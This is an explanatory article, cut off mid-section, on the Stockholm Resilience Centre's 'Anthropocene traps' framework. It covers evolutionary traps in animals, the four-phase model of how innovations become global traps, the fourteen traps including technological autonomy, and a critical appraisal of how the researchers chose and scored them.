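# Technology and artificial intelligence in the Anthropocene traps framework

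## What is an evolutionary trap, and how can a civilization be in one?

An evolutionary trap is a situation in which a response that used to benefit an organism now harms it because the environment has changed. Biologists introduced the idea to explain why animals sometimes choose food, mates or nesting sites that are bad for them. In 2023 a group of researchers centred on the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a sustainability research institute at Stockholm University, applied it to industrial civilization as a whole. They proposed that humanity faces fourteen global "Anthropocene traps", among them ecological overshoot, nuclear weapons and a growing reliance on artificial intelligence and robotics. Applying the concept to human society changed both its definition and the tests a case must pass to count as a trap.

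### Traps in animals

Animals can rarely see the consequences of a choice when they make it. A bird settling in a patch of forest in spring does not know how many insects it will find there later in the season, so it goes by a cue, such as fresh green leaves, that went along with good feeding for its ancestors. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes an evolutionary trap as what results when people suddenly alter an environment so that the cue remains but the good outcome no longer follows, and the animal's evolved response now lowers its chances of surviving or reproducing. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, leave the nest at night and crawl towards the light of the open horizon, which on a dark beach leads them to the sea. On a beach with lit buildings, the same response takes them inland, where few survive.

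The Stockholm group's own example is seabirds eating plastic. Factories began making plastic on an industrial scale only in the 1940s, so seabirds have had little time to adapt to it. Smell seems to be part of the problem. Plastic that has been in the sea for a long time gives off dimethyl sulfide, and according to the review *Exploiting common senses*, the prey of many seabirds releases the same compound, so birds that hunt by that smell will also find plastic. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition*, a study of short-tailed shearwaters on Phillip Island in Australia, cites an earlier survey there that found plastic in the gut of every beachcast fledgling it covered in 2010.

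The problem extends well beyond seabirds. Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades (2021), in *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, counted at least 1,565 species that have been recorded eating plastic. They explain this with signal detection theory, the study of how a receiver tells a meaningful signal from something that resembles it. A foraging animal can make two errors: it can swallow something worthless or pass up something good. It eats an item only if the item's cues are strong enough to pass an acceptance threshold, which natural selection sets according to how much harm each error does. Plastic adds a huge number of worthless items whose cues overlap with those of food, so a threshold that worked well before plastic now leads animals to eat a lot of it. Hunger makes this worse because a starving animal becomes less choosy.

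Santos and colleagues doubt that animals can learn to avoid plastic, because the damage from eating it is mostly chronic and comes too long after the meal for the animal to connect the two. Selection for better discrimination is possible but could be slow. The remaining option is human intervention, whose prospects vary a lot from trap to trap. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) describes the giant jewel beetle, whose males mobbed discarded brown beer bottles and ignored real females nearby, because the bumps around the base of the bottles looked like a cluster of females. The manufacturer later dropped the bumps from its design, and the males went back to mating. No single redesign of plastic would put off all the affected species, because their senses are too varied, and Santos and colleagues conclude that people have to make less of it.

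Biologists distinguish two kinds of trap by what the animal prefers. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, illustrate them with an imaginary insect-eating bird that settles wherever the vegetation looks fresh and green. Suppose forest managers spray one part of the forest and kill the insects. The leaves look the same everywhere, so the bird is as likely to settle in the sprayed part as in the unsprayed part. This is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look fresher than normal, birds will leave good habitat to settle in the sprayed part. This is a severe trap, as the bottles were for the beetles. A severe trap should do more harm to the population because good habitat nearby no longer protects the birds.

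Robertson and Hutto require three pieces of evidence to demonstrate a trap of either kind: the animals prefer one option or like both equally, a reasonable measure of fitness (survival or reproduction) differs between the options, and animals that took the preferred or equally preferred option have lower fitness. In 2006, only a few published cases met all three criteria. In 2019, Robertson and Blumstein reviewed 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species of known conservation status, covering 100 species in all.

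Plastic does not clearly fit the definition of an evolutionary trap. In laboratory studies, animals have often eaten plastic as readily as food or less readily, though some studies found that they preferred it. Santos and colleagues use the two types of trap described in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013), and say that too little is known about wild animals to decide which type plastic belongs to. On a strict reading, an animal that likes plastic less than food but eats it because it is so abundant would be in neither type of trap.

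### From seabirds to societies

Extending the idea to humans requires three more terms. Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, use "Anthropocene" for the present period, when globally connected industrial societies are the main driver of change in the Earth system. Cultural evolution is change in what people learn from one another. Someone invents a practice, others copy it or fail to, and the surviving practices accumulate over generations without requiring genetic change. A polycrisis is a set of global crises that interact and worsen one another, so dealing with each alone may not work.

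The Stockholm group's *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024; released ahead of print in 2023) asks whether modern societies might be as naive about their own course as seabirds are about plastic. It moves from seabirds to societies in three steps, each of which changes the concept of an evolutionary trap.

The Anthropocene traps framework starts from the example of the seabird, which fits biologists' usual description of an evolutionary trap. An individual animal responds to a cue, and its survival or reproduction suffers as a result.

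Jørgensen and colleagues next apply the concept to individual humans, using the example of people who eat too much sugar where it is plentiful. Researchers who study humans usually call this "evolutionary mismatch" and keep the word "trap" for other species. Jørgensen and colleagues regret this split because they suspect it has kept people from looking hard at the cues that maintain traps in human life. The bigger change at this step is that they measure harm by well-being as well as biological fitness. Humans are a cultural species, able to interpret their situation and plan ahead, and what goes badly for a person need not reduce how many children they have. Someone whose health fails at sixty after decades of poor diet may have had an ordinary number of children. Well-being has an objective part, such as access to sanitation and healthcare, which surveys can record. It also has a subjective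 part, which is how content people say they are and how able they feel to pursue their goals.

Finally, the framework applies the concept to global society, with climate change and nuclear weapons as the examples. Here, what turns harmful is a practice, or several practices together, that whole societies share and pass on. Individual well-being still counts, but the framework covers large regional or global trends in it, as well as the conditions on which it depends. The social conditions are working institutions, the production of goods and services, and the infrastructure that moves people and energy. The environmental conditions are a stable Earth system and ecosystems that continue to supply what people need.

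In this framework, an Anthropocene trap is a phenomenon at the scale of global society, with dynamics that span at least several continents, that makes one or more human practices maladaptive. A practice is maladaptive if it damages human well-being, whether in small increments or catastrophically.

Jørgensen and colleagues reasonably call their switch from fitness to well-being pragmatic. They acknowledge that they do not try to settle what fitness means for a species that changes its own traits on purpose, a question on which scholars of cultural evolution still disagree. The switch lets them assess very different harms by a single measure. It also lets them treat well-being as a goal that people can deliberately work towards, whereas seabirds do not deliberately pursue fitness.

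When the concept is extended from animals to civilizations, the organism is no longer clearly separate from the change that traps it. Industrial societies produced the warming climate to which they are now poorly suited, whereas beetles did not design the beer bottles that trap them. This is only a partial break with biology, since biologists already study niche construction, in which organisms remake their surroundings and so alter the selection that acts on them. But an Anthropocene trap is largely of humanity's own making, and humanity could in principle change the conditions that create it.

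The second loss is the comparison between options. Severe and equal-preference traps differ in what an animal chooses when it has two habitats available, but there is no second global civilization to compare with ours. Jørgensen and colleagues instead describe the two kinds by their effect on populations. A severe trap more readily causes a decline, while the effects of an equal-preference trap are hard to detect without an experiment. They then drop the distinction for global purposes, citing its obvious limitations, and judge severity by which areas of well-being a trap has reached. If food production fails, for instance, people might first report being unsure of their next meal, then become undernourished, and eventually more children might die.

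### What counts as an Anthropocene trap

Jørgensen and colleagues set three criteria for a potential Anthropocene trap:

1. One can describe it as having evolved from a process that was adaptive at first.
2. At the global level it shows signs of undesirable effects on human well-being, or someone has hypothesized that it will show such signs in the future.
3. It has a trapping mechanism, which makes the harm harder to escape once the mechanism is active.

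Fossil fuel infrastructure clearly meets all the criteria for an evolutionary trap. It gave people cheap energy, but it now contributes heavily to climate change and to air pollution, which damages health. The money already invested in it delays the move to other energy sources.

Under the second half of the second criterion, a plausible hypothesis about future harm is enough to count something as a trap, whereas a biologist has to measure lower fitness before claiming an animal trap. This matters for AI because, at the time of the assessment, the researchers considered many of its effects largely unknown, and the only harm they named as already under investigation was the amplification of social biases. AI would have had a weak claim to a place on the list if the rule had required observed global damage. Its inclusion among the fourteen traps shows that the researchers found the worry credible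 and the mechanism plausible, but it is not in itself evidence that AI has made people worse off.

I​s the looser rule a mistake? Probably not, given the third criterion. If the harm becomes hard to escape once the trapping mechanism is active, then a rule that waits for clear global harm will tend to recognize traps when it is already late to leave them. Nuclear weapons show the difficulty. Their catastrophic effects have so far been mostly local, and few people would want to see the global version before calling the situation a trap. The price of the rule is that the list mixes well-documented damage with forecasts, and a reader has to keep track of which is which. (How well the evidence supports the individual traps is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

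The criteria also distinguish traps from mistakes and crises. A mistake is a bad choice from the start, like building a bridge that nobody needed, whereas a trap begins with something that worked, and people may have good local reasons to continue with it long after its total effect has turned negative. A crisis is an episode, such as a pandemic. The corresponding trap is the global connectivity that lets a new pathogen cross continents. That connectivity exists before and after the outbreak, and societies cannot easily give it up because so much else depends on it.

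Older uses of "trap" in sustainability research are subtly different. In a poverty trap, a household may be too poor to make the investments that would lift it out of poverty. In a rigidity trap, an institution has become so tightly organized that it can no longer adapt. Modellers usually represent such traps as undesirable stable equilibria. In the simplest version, the system's state *x* changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), and the trap is a point *x*\* where *f*(*x*\*) = 0 and *f* slopes downwards, so the system returns to *x*\* after any small push. For example, a poor household that receives a small gift spends it on daily needs and remains as poor as before.

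Jørgensen and colleagues argue that in many Anthropocene traps the system keeps changing. Their example is antibiotic resistance. Doctors use a new drug, resistant strains spread, researchers look for another drug, and the cycle begins again. Resistance never gets close to an equilibrium, but the path it follows is stable. If *x̄*(*t*) is the system's path over time, nearby paths bend back towards it, so efforts to leave it tend to fade even as the system keeps moving. A society can therefore innovate constantly and still be in a trap, if each innovation keeps it on the same path.

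In the Anthropocene traps framework, some traps, those without adaptation, may still fit the older picture of a fixed state. The framework describes the rest with a verbal model in four phases, from the first innovation to the point where leaving the trap becomes very hard. A mathematical treatment may in some cases need entirely new modelling techniques.

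## How does a useful innovation turn into a global trap?

Jørgensen and colleagues describe four phases. People adopt something that works (initiation), and much of the world comes to depend on it (scaling). It does harm that people fail to notice or act on (masking), and eventually it becomes very hard to give up (trapping). Their running example is antibiotic resistance, which has a long enough history to cover all four phases.

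### From penicillin to resistant infections

A trap starts with an innovation, which may be a technology, an institution or a practice. Penicillin, for example, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928, gave doctors a cure for bacterial infections that had often been fatal. Jørgensen and colleagues group synthetic pesticides with antibiotics because both kill organisms that can evolve resistance.

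In the scaling phase, the innovation spreads around the world and other activities come to rely on it. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, a plain-language guide to the framework, dates this phase to roughly the 1950s to the 1990s for antibiotics. Hospitals, surgeons and livestock farmers came to rely on a steady supply of new drug classes, and when bacteria resisted one class, doctors moved on to the next. Fishing fleets have similarly moved to a new stock after the old one collapsed. Each move solves the immediate problem, but this kind of step-by-step adaptation mostly corrects harms that are short-term, local and monitored. A hospital soon notices when a drug stops working on its own wards, but is much less likely to notice that its prescriptions are contributing to resistance in another country ten years later.

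During masking, the harm has begun, but the people causing it see little of it or see it and do not respond. For example, people took antibiotics for granted while resistant strains spread between countries, and poor monitoring delayed the response. Jørgensen and colleagues think global connections are the main reason for masking in general. People used to live with most of the damage they did to their surroundings, such as a polluted village well, and this put strong pressure on them to change their behaviour. Trade and urbanization weaken this pressure because the damage now often happens somewhere else.

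In the trapping phase, at least one mechanism makes it extremely difficult to change course, and serious harm becomes more likely. Antibiotics have two such mechanisms. Modern health systems depend on them, so doctors cannot simply stop prescribing them. Bacteria might also become resistant to every available drug, known as pan-drug resistance, which Jørgensen and colleagues list as a potential tipping point.

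Antibiotic resistance already does great harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotic treatment (*WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide*, PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, 2025). Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics the WHO monitors. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 directly to resistance (*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, 2024). They forecast that the toll could reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 under business as usual, according to the review *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*.

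These figures show that resistance is a serious problem, but it is only a trap if it is hard to leave. *ESKAPE pathogens rapidly develop resistance against antibiotics in development in vitro* (2025) provides better evidence on that point. This laboratory study tested 13 antibiotics, all either still in development or introduced after 2017, on four dangerous species of bacteria. Resistance strong enough to matter in the clinic arose within 60 days, and some of the mutations responsible already exist in natural populations. The 60-day timescale does not carry over directly to hospitals, but the result suggests that bacteria will develop resistance to the next set of drugs as they did to the last.

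### Why a trap can keep moving

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the stable path of antibiotic resistance in words, but a simple model shows what could keep it stable. Let *N* be the number of antibiotics introduced so far and *L* the number that resistance has made useless. Both numbers keep rising, but the lead, *N* − *L*, the number of drugs that still work, could stay roughly constant for decades. When the lead shrinks, governments worry and pay for research. When it grows, doctors and farmers relax and use the drugs more freely, which speeds up resistance.

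Suppose that a new discovery pushes the lead above its usual level by an amount *y*, and that these reactions pull it back at a rate proportional to *y*:

d*y*/d*t* = −*ky*, so *y*(*t*) = *y*(0)e^(−*kt*)

If *k* is 0.1 per year, half the benefit of the discovery is gone after about seven years. A larger discovery gives a larger lead, but that lead fades at the same rate. To get off the path, people have to change the reactions, for example by keeping use low even when drugs are plentiful or by preventing infections so that fewer patients need treatment.

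According to the review of pediatric infections, deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than 50% between 1990 and 2021, largely because of immunization, infection prevention and better access to care. Better access to care presumably includes access to antibiotics, so not all of the decline came from needing them less. Still, the decline shows that societies can reduce much of the harm while bacteria continue to evolve resistance.

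The simple model assumes that research speeds up whenever the lead shrinks. If it doesn't, the lead falls towards zero until almost nothing works. GEDB's *Evolutionary traps for humanity*, a page from the Swedish research programme that the lead researcher belongs to, describes the traps as "dead ends", which fits this outcome better than an endless arms race. The right description could differ from trap to trap. A realistic model would also have to combine sudden events, such as the arrival of a new drug, with the continuous evolution of bacteria, and fast processes with slow ones. Jørgensen and colleagues list both among the unsolved modelling problems.

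### What makes a trap hard to leave

Jørgensen and colleagues found five trapping mechanisms among the fourteen traps. Several can act on the same trap.

Constraints limit which changes are possible. Evolution needs variation, so a system that has become too uniform has few alternatives when conditions change. Food production is the main example. Globaia notes that three crops supply half of the world's calories, so if one fails, farmers have few established alternatives at the necessary scale. Constraints also arise when two traits are linked so that improving one worsens the other.

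Tipping points are thresholds beyond which a system moves into a new state or onto a new path. Some involve hysteresis, which means the change is much harder to undo than to cause. For example, an ice sheet that collapses at a certain level of warming might regrow only if temperatures fall well below that level. Delays make this worse because the climate keeps responding to past emissions, so people may commit themselves to crossing a threshold before they see it happen.

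Conflict can hold a trap in place even when everyone involved understands it. Each party would be worse off acting alone, and the parties cannot agree to act together. In climate negotiations, low- and middle-income countries see little short-term benefit in rapid action if it slows their growth, while high-income countries are not on track to meet their own goals. Powerful companies or states with an interest in the current arrangement can also block a change that would benefit most people.

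Permanence applies mainly to technology. A material technology is unlikely to disappear entirely once invented, because people record it and teach it to others, and cheap digital storage makes its loss even less likely. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, since no treaty can remove the knowledge of how to build them. However, permanence only keeps a technology available and does not force anyone to use it. Nuclear powers have reduced their total number of warheads while still knowing how to make them. Explaining why a society continues to rely on a technology therefore usually requires another mechanism as well.

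A scale mismatch occurs when people make decisions at one scale in space or time and the consequences fall at another. Someone buying cheap clothes sees the price but not the polluted river beside a factory on another continent. Scale mismatch overlaps a lot with masking. It becomes a trapping mechanism when the decision and its consequences are hard to bring back together. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty is a weaker kind of irreversibility than the permanence of a technology, but think it could matter just as much in practice.

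### A constructed example: the cost of going back

An invented example, not taken from Jørgensen and colleagues, shows how masking and trapping can combine. A company automates a task and saves 10 units of money a year. The automation also causes a hidden harm that costs nothing in year 0 and grows by 2 units a year. The net loss in year *t* is 2*t* − 10, so the company sees a net gain until year 5. Returning to manual work costs 20 units in year 0. This cost rises by 25% a year as skilled workers leave, so in year *t* it is 20 × 1.25^*t*.

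The owner sees the current net loss but does not realize it will grow. Each year, she assumes the next ten years will be like this one, and she goes back if 10 × (2*t* − 10) exceeds the cost of going back.

| Year | Ten years of the visible net loss | Cost of going back if it rises 25% a year | Cost of going back if it rises 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 61 | 26 |
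| 7 | 40 | 95 | 28 |
| 10 | 100 | 186 | 33 |
| 15 | 200 | 568 | 42 |

When the cost rises by 25% a year, going back never pays. The visible loss comes closest to the cost in years 9 and 10, when it reaches about 54% of it, and then falls further behind. When the cost rises by 5% a year, the owner goes back in year 7, when the visible loss is 40 and the cost is 28. The threshold above which she never goes back is a little under 18% a year. A company could easily be above that threshold without knowing it, because the automation looks like a success for the first five years either way.

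With perfect foresight at the start, the owner would have seen a total net loss of 620 over years 0 to 30, against an exit cost of 20. She would also do much better if she still looked only ten years ahead but included the growth of the harm. Even with the 25% rise, she would go back in year 3, when the ten-year loss is 50 and the exit cost is 39. But the automation still makes a net gain of 4 units a year at that point, so she would have to abandon something profitable because of a forecast.

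Distance makes the problem worse. If half the harm falls on people outside the company, the owner sees only half of it, so she waits until year 14 instead of year 7, even with the 5% rise.

Permanence plays no part in this example, since the company could delete the software tomorrow. Going back would still be just as hard, because the company lacks people who can do the work. Lost skills are closer to a constraint because the alternatives have disappeared.

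### Three families of traps

Jørgensen and colleagues sort the fourteen traps into three families according to the processes that produce them.

The global traps come from multi-level selection, which is selection acting on groups as well as individuals, so that groups that cooperate well can outcompete others. Over thousands of years, this favoured larger and better organized societies. The process forms a loop, and each of its five steps carries its own risk:

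1. Larger societies let their members specialize. Too much specialization removes the variety that would help them absorb shocks (the simplification trap).
2. Specialization makes production more efficient, and the economy grows. Institutions may then pursue growth even at the expense of well-being (growth-for-growth).
3. A growing economy needs more resources, and continued extraction can damage the Earth system (overshoot).
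4. Societies may fight one another over resources (division).
5. They may instead cooperate and trade, which connects them more closely and lets diseases and other shocks travel further (contagion).

Closer connections make even larger forms of organization possible, and the loop begins again. But the loop works less well globally. Competition with outsiders helped hold earlier groups together, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders to compete with. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore expect global cooperation to be less stable than cooperation at lower levels. This is a problem because many of the harms the loop produces need a global response.

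The technology traps come from an innovation loop driven by two processes. First, innovations have unintended consequences, which people often prefer to deal with by inventing something else, and the new inventions cause problems of their own. Second, inventions accumulate, so later inventors have more parts to combine. Jørgensen and colleagues call this accumulation a ratchet effect. For example, 10 technologies can form 45 different pairs, while 20 can form 190. Most pairs will be useless, but the number of possible inventions still grows much faster than the number of existing ones.

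The five technology traps are outcomes of the whole loop, not of particular steps. Jørgensen and colleagues regard infrastructure lock-in and chemical pollution as the more basic outcomes. The other three appear only with advanced technology: weapons that could exterminate humanity, autonomous systems whose actions do not match human goals, and the spread of false information through digital media.

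The structural traps are by-products of the speed and connectedness that the other two loops create. Globaia describes a separate loop behind each family, but Jørgensen and colleagues mark only two reinforcing loops in their diagram, and the structural family has none of its own. Two processes produce it instead:

- Shifting baselines are changes in what people consider normal. A fisher who starts work when stocks are already low may not realize how much has disappeared. Rapid change and an overload of information both make it easier to lose knowledge of the past. This leads to short-termism.
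- Masked interactions are effects that people do not see because long supply chains and other distant connections hide them. These contribute to overconsumption, to city dwellers' loss of contact with the ecosystems that support them, and to the weakening of local communities as social life moves online.

This family has the weakest basis in evolutionary theory. Shifting baselines and masked interactions are established ideas in sustainability science, but researchers have rarely treated them as evolutionary processes. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that they are evolutionary because cultural evolution depends on the information that people pass on, and both processes make that information less useful. The argument is reasonable, but it better explains why people fail to correct a harmful practice than how the practice arose.

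The two loops also feed each other, so a solution in one can speed up the other. The resource needs of growing societies are one of the problems that people try to solve with technology. Larger and more cooperative societies can invent more, and new technology allows further specialization and growth.

The table shows Jørgensen and colleagues' 2023 assessment. Phase 1 is initiation, 2 scaling, 3 masking and 4 trapping. A range means the trap could be in either phase. The trend refers to one or two selected indicators for each trap, such as footprints for overconsumption.

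| Trap | What goes wrong | Trapping mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | | | | |
| 1. Simplification | Specialized systems become vulnerable to shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| 2. Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
| 3. Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth system past tipping points | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
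| 4. Division | Unstable cooperation raises the risk of international conflict | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| 5. Contagion | Global connections spread diseases and other shocks | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| **Technology** | | | | |
| 6. Infrastructure lock-in | Past investment keeps harmful infrastructure in use | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
| 7. Chemical pollution | Complex or persistent compounds do long-term harm | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
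| 8. Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| 9. Technological autonomy | Reliance on automation backfires as systems become misaligned with human needs | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| 10. Dis- and misinformation | Digital technology amplifies false information | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| **Structural** | | | | |
| 11. Short-termism | People favour short-term over long-term benefits | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
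| 12. Overconsumption | Consumers are far from the effects of production | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| 13. Biosphere disconnect | People lose awareness of what ecosystems do for them | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| 14. Local social capital loss | Digital life weakens local ties and creates echo chambers | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

Jørgensen and colleagues use antibiotic resistance to explain how a trap develops, but they don't list it as a separate trap. They include it under two others, counting its deaths as evidence of the harm done by chemical pollution and mentioning resistant infections under contagion.

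A mixed trend can cover quite different situations. Many older forms of chemical pollution have declined while new ones have increased. Investment in renewable energy has grown, but so has the stock of fossil fuel infrastructure that investors will want to keep using. There are fewer nuclear warheads than before but slightly more nuclear powers, and some countries have abandoned disarmament treaties.

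On this assessment, only technological autonomy and local social capital loss have clearly not reached the trapping phase. If the four-phase model is right, societies still have the best chance of escaping these two traps without much difficulty, but the harms of both are also especially easy to miss.

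## How well supported are the fourteen traps?

The phases and trends in the 2023 assessment are expert judgements. Jørgensen and colleagues chose the traps through discussions at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Three of the researchers then scored the traps, using published data, earlier research and their own opinions.

### How the researchers chose the traps

The work ran from 2020 to 2022 and began with an open questionnaire for the centre's employees about what drives the Anthropocene and why. The 28 people who answered named 61 processes. Their answers convinced the researchers that the list had to cover technology, society and the economy as well as ecosystems.

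Participants differed widely in how much they knew about evolution, so the researchers held four seminars with 12 speakers from inside and outside the centre. The outside speakers included David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing advocate of multi-level selection. Ten participants, all of whom later co-authored the paper, then wrote down candidate traps. Eight of the ten met for half a day to merge similar suggestions and look for gaps. Fourteen people attended a second half-day workshop, including some who had suggested no traps and came to scrutinize the others' work. The group agreed on the criteria, the final list and the general model of how traps develop.

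The order of these steps limits what the results can show. Participants heard about multi-level selection before they proposed any traps, so it is not surprising that five of the traps fit that theory well. The group settled the criteria and the list together, so it never tested the criteria on cases that someone else had collected. The researchers also derived the four phases from the fourteen traps and then used the phases to assess the same traps. Applying the model to new cases would be a stronger test.

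### What the scores show

Jørgensen and two co-authors, Raf Jansen and Daniel Avila Ortega, scored the traps with input from the rest of the group. They concluded that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the trapping phase, though four of these might only have reached the masking phase. They judged 10 traps to be growing.

They also report an average phase of 3.67. The midpoints of the published ranges give 3.64, and the average could be anywhere from 3.43 to 3.86 depending on which end of each range is right. The average doesn't mean much, because the phases are steps in a sequence and there is no reason to think the steps are equally large. The median is more robust, since it is 4 whichever end of the ranges is used.

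The boundaries between phases are imprecise. Globaia's guide takes its phases from the researchers' supplementary data, yet it places infrastructure lock-in only in the masking phase and overconsumption somewhere between masking and trapping. By the guide's classification, 11 traps could be in the trapping phase, but only seven clearly are.

The three scorers also judged how each trap affects each of the others. This gives 14 × 13 = 182 effects, since the effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. They rated each effect on a five-point scale from dampening to amplifying, with "neutral or uncertain" in the middle. About half of the effects received the middle rating, which covers both pairs that probably do not interact and pairs whose interaction is uncertain.

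The published totals do not add up. In the body of the paper, Jørgensen and colleagues count 87 effects that are not neutral, then list 83 as amplifying and 6 as dampening, which makes 89. One of the numbers must be wrong. The percentages they give elsewhere leave two ways to repair the count:

| Amplifying | Dampening | Total | Share of all 182 | Share of non-neutral effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
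| 81 | 6 | 87 | 45% and 3% | 93% and 7% |
| 83 | 4 | 87 | 46% and 2% | 95% and 5% |

The abstract gives 45% and 3%, which fits counts of 81 and 6. The body gives 95% and 5%, which fits 83 and 4. The researchers repeated 45% and 3% in a 2024 conference abstract, also called *Evolution of the polycrisis*. Globaia has published both versions, with 93% and 7% in its guide and 95% and 5% in its interactive simulation, *Anthropocene Traps* (2026). The 81 and 6 version looks more likely, but only a recount of the supplementary table that lists every pair can settle it. The error makes little difference to the main finding, since more than nine in ten of the non-neutral effects are amplifying either way.

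The researchers' inferences from the counts are less secure. They single out four traps (division, short-termism, overconsumption and technological autonomy) because each amplifies eight others, and they suggest that addressing a couple of the traps could relieve several more. The other ten traps amplify about five others on average, so a few changed scores could reorder the list. The counts also leave out how strong each effect is, so a trap with one powerful effect could matter more than a trap with eight weak ones.

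### Would other experts find the same traps?

The list of traps may reflect the outlook of one institute. Specialists in public health or labour economics might have proposed different traps, or divided the same problems differently. However, the researchers invited outside speakers and backed the links in their causal diagrams with published research. They also write, "Rather than conclusive, this assessment should be seen as a first step".

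The scoring is easier to check than the list, because a second panel could score the same 182 pairs without seeing the original answers. Jørgensen and colleagues call the scoring "internally cross-validated" opinion, with other authors helping to settle disputes, but they don't report how often the three scorers agreed at first.

Raw agreement between the panels would be misleading, because some of it would be luck. Suppose both panels rate 44.5% of pairs as amplifying, 3.3% as dampening and the rest as neutral, but assign these ratings at random. They would still agree on 0.445² + 0.033² + 0.522² ≈ 47% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

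κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the panels agreed on 70% of pairs, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.43, which most researchers would call moderate. That result would support the general pattern of amplification but not the exact ranking of traps.

### Are the criteria too broad?

Many successful practices have later done some harm, and the criteria accept harm that researchers have only hypothesized. Globaia applied the criteria to twenty episodes from Homer's *Odyssey* and found matches for thirteen of the fourteen traps. This shows how broadly the criteria can apply, though that was not quite Globaia's purpose. The exception was contagion, because there is too little traffic between Homer's islands to spread a disease.

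This exercise is a bit unfair to the framework, because an Anthropocene trap has to operate across several continents and nothing that happens to one ship's crew does. Even applied this loosely, the criteria also excluded a storm that blows the fleet off course, because it did not begin as a useful practice.

A more serious problem is that the researchers collected only traps, with no comparison group of innovations that spread around the world and caused harm but proved possible to abandon. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would be a good candidate. They were useful and widespread, and their damage to the ozone layer went unnoticed for decades, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out and largely succeeded. Without such cases, nobody can say how often a practice that reaches the masking phase becomes a trap, or what the escapes have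 in common.

The researchers accept that the risk of traps may sometimes be unavoidable, and that any solution meant to advance sustainable development could start a new trap. This is probably true, but it makes the framework more useful as a list of things to watch for than as a way to predict which innovations will turn out badly.

### Can one indicator stand for a whole trap?

Jørgensen and colleagues assessed most of the traps using one concrete indicator each, which they chose based on their expertise and the available evidence. This made the work feasible, but some indicators represent their traps poorly.

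Division, for example, is about the breakdown of cooperation between countries. The researchers plot the number of armed conflicts that involve at least one state and cause at least 25 deaths a year. That number includes governments fighting rebels inside their own borders, and it gives a small insurgency the same weight as a war between great powers. For chemical pollution, the indicator is the shortfall in assessing chemicals, which is a reasonable measure of how much harm could be hidden but not of how much harm there is.

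Some trends also have little data behind them. According to Globaia, growth-for-growth, short-termism and local social capital loss have no defensible global time series, yet all three are among the ten traps the researchers judged to be growing. The paper's main evidence on short-termism is that governments and businesses continue to focus on short-term growth, which shows that the problem persists but not that it is getting worse. For contagion, the researchers acknowledge that better monitoring might explain part of the apparent rise in outbreaks.

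The evidence that the climate is warming and that bacteria are becoming resistant to antibiotics comes from large bodies of research that do not depend on the scoring exercise. The scores for the better-measured traps mostly summarize existing knowledge, while those for short-termism and local social capital loss depend much more on the scorers' judgement.

### Who is in the trap?

Public accounts of the framework tend to treat humanity as a single actor. SciTechDaily, a science news site, quotes the lead researcher as saying that "the human species has been too successful", and a news item from the Beijer Institute (2024), a partner institute in Stockholm, quotes his call for "collective human agency". This wording can hide the fact that some people gain from a trap while others are harmed by it.

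Suppose a practice gives one billion people a benefit of 5 units each and takes 1 unit from each of the other seven billion. The net effect is a loss of 2 billion units, so the practice is maladaptive for humanity as a whole. But the billion who benefit are not trapped in any ordinary sense, and if they control the practice, they have little reason to give it up.

The paper is more careful than the publicity. Jørgensen and colleagues write mostly about modern industrialized societies, discuss the different interests of rich and poor countries, and recognize that powerful actors can keep a harmful system in place. But little of this is reflected in the scores. The paper assigns each trap one phase and one trend for the entire world, and lists conflict as a trapping mechanism for only three of the fourteen. Overshoot is not among the three, even though climate negotiations are the paper's main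 example of conflicting interests.

The cause of a trap affects what people should do about it. The assessment attributes overconsumption to scale mismatch. If that is right, better information about distant damage should help. But if consumers know about the damage and buy the goods anyway because it harms someone else, better labels will do little, and the people harmed need the power to make others pay or stop. Each explanation is probably true of some consumers, and a single global score cannot show the proportions.

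### The dispute over group selection

The five global traps rest on multi-level selection, one of the more disputed ideas in evolutionary theory. Its logic is easiest to see in an equation. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group and *w* the average number of people who learn their behaviour from each member of that group. The change in the overall share of cooperators, Δ*p̄*, is then given by a version of the Price equation:

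*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)

The covariance term measures selection between groups and is positive when groups with more cooperators spread their behaviour faster. The other term measures the average change within groups and is negative when cooperating puts the individual at a disadvantage.

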